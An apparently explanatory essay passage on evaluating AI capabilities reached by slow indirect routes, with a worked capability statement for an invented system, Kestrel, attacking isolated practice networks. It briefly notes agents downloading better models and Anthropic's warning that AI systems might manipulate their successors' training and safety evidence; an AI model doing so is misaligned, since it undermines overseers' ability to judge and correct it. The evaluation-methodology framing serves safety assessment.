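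Testers therefore have to rely partly on testing individual stages of a route. If a system can't write useful training examples or get a training run to finish, it is unlikely to retrain itself successfully. This evidence takes fewer resources to collect, but it applies only to routes that need the tested stage. A system that can't train a model might still download a better one, as some agents did in PostTrainBench.

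### Two opposite errors

An assessor who ignores slow routes may declare a system safe based on tests that will soon be out of date. Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between Risk Reports. The company has to publish further analysis sooner if it deploys a significantly more capable model, but an unnoticed 30-day route could be complete long before the next report. The error is worse when a developer releases the weights, because it can't take them back if somebody later finds a way to make the model dangerous.

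The opposite error is to treat a system as already able to solve a problem when its route to the solution needs many months, a data centre and people's consent. This is open to the triviality objection, since almost any model that can help with AI research would count as having the abilities of its distant successors. It also overlooks people's chances to refuse the data centre, stop the training run or test the successor before anyone uses it.

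Those opportunities matter only if people would use them. A company that wants a better model will normally consent to training one, so the need for consent is a weak obstacle when the dangerous ability is a by-product of general improvement. It is a much stronger obstacle when the system would need a separate training run with no legitimate purpose. The requirement is also a weaker safeguard if the system helps prepare the evidence people use to decide. Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely within an AI company might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

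People may not notice a slow route either. According to Zinner, Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of its filing, dated 2 November, that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. If a company can miss a change in the pace of its own research, people won't necessarily interrupt a route just because it takes a long time.

The right balance between the two errors depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Logging training runs and restricting access to the weights are relatively easy, so a company can reasonably do both when it merely suspects that an indirect route exists. Withholding a useful model is a bigger sacrifice and calls for evidence that the route would work in the time available. In either case, both errors are easier to avoid if the assessor reports the indirect route separately from the system's direct ability.

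### A worked statement

Suppose a company is assessing an invented system called Kestrel, which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets it run code. The testers build a series of practice computer networks, all of about the same difficulty and cut off from the outside world. They want to know whether Kestrel can break into one. Using the bounded form of a capability claim, they write one statement about its direct ability and another about a 30-day indirect route:

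| | Direct ability | 30-day indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| System | Kestrel, original weights and scaffold | The same, with a training program and a copy of its weights |
| Success condition | Administrator control of a new practice network, confirmed by the testers | The same |
| Permitted changes | None | Writing tools, changing the scaffold, retraining copies |
| Resources per trial | $100 of computing | $50,000 of computing |
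| Time | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Help | None | None after the trial begins |
| Required reliability | 10% | 10% |
| Result | 0 successes in 60 trials | 3 successes in 8 trials |
| Success rate, at 95% confidence | Below 5% | Above 11% |
| Verdict | Cannot | Can |

Each figure in the row above the verdict is a one-sided limit. If the required reliability were 50%, the first verdict would stay the same, but the second would be unsettled, because the observed rate is about 38% (three successes in eight trials) and the true rate could well be above 50%.

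The statement should also describe what happened in the five failures. Suppose that in four of them Kestrel trained a copy that was no better than the original, and in the fifth it ran out of money. The company would then know that training is the usual weak point, and that a better training program could make the route considerably more reliable.

As with AlphaProof, however, the difference may come from the extra computing rather than the retraining. For $50,000, the testers could have run 500 direct trials. If the unchanged system had a success rate of only 0.1%, it would probably have failed all of the first 60 trials, but it would have had a 39% chance of at least one success in 500, which is about as good as the indirect route. The testers should therefore give an unchanged copy of Kestrel the same money and 30 days. If it does equally well, restricting access to the weights would not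 help much, and the company should limit the computing budget instead.

The comparison is expensive. The 60 direct trials cost at most $6,000 and the eight indirect trials at most $400,000. Eight more trials with an unchanged copy would cost up to another $400,000. A company that can't afford this might run fewer long trials and rely more on tests of individual stages, but it should then claim less in its statement.

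The statement also needs an expiry date and a description of where it applies. The second column describes what might happen if somebody with $50,000 stole the weights, or if the company gave Kestrel a training program and stopped watching the cluster. It doesn't apply to customers who use Kestrel over the internet, because they can't reach its weights. A new scaffold, a cheaper training method or a larger budget would be a reason to repeat the tests.
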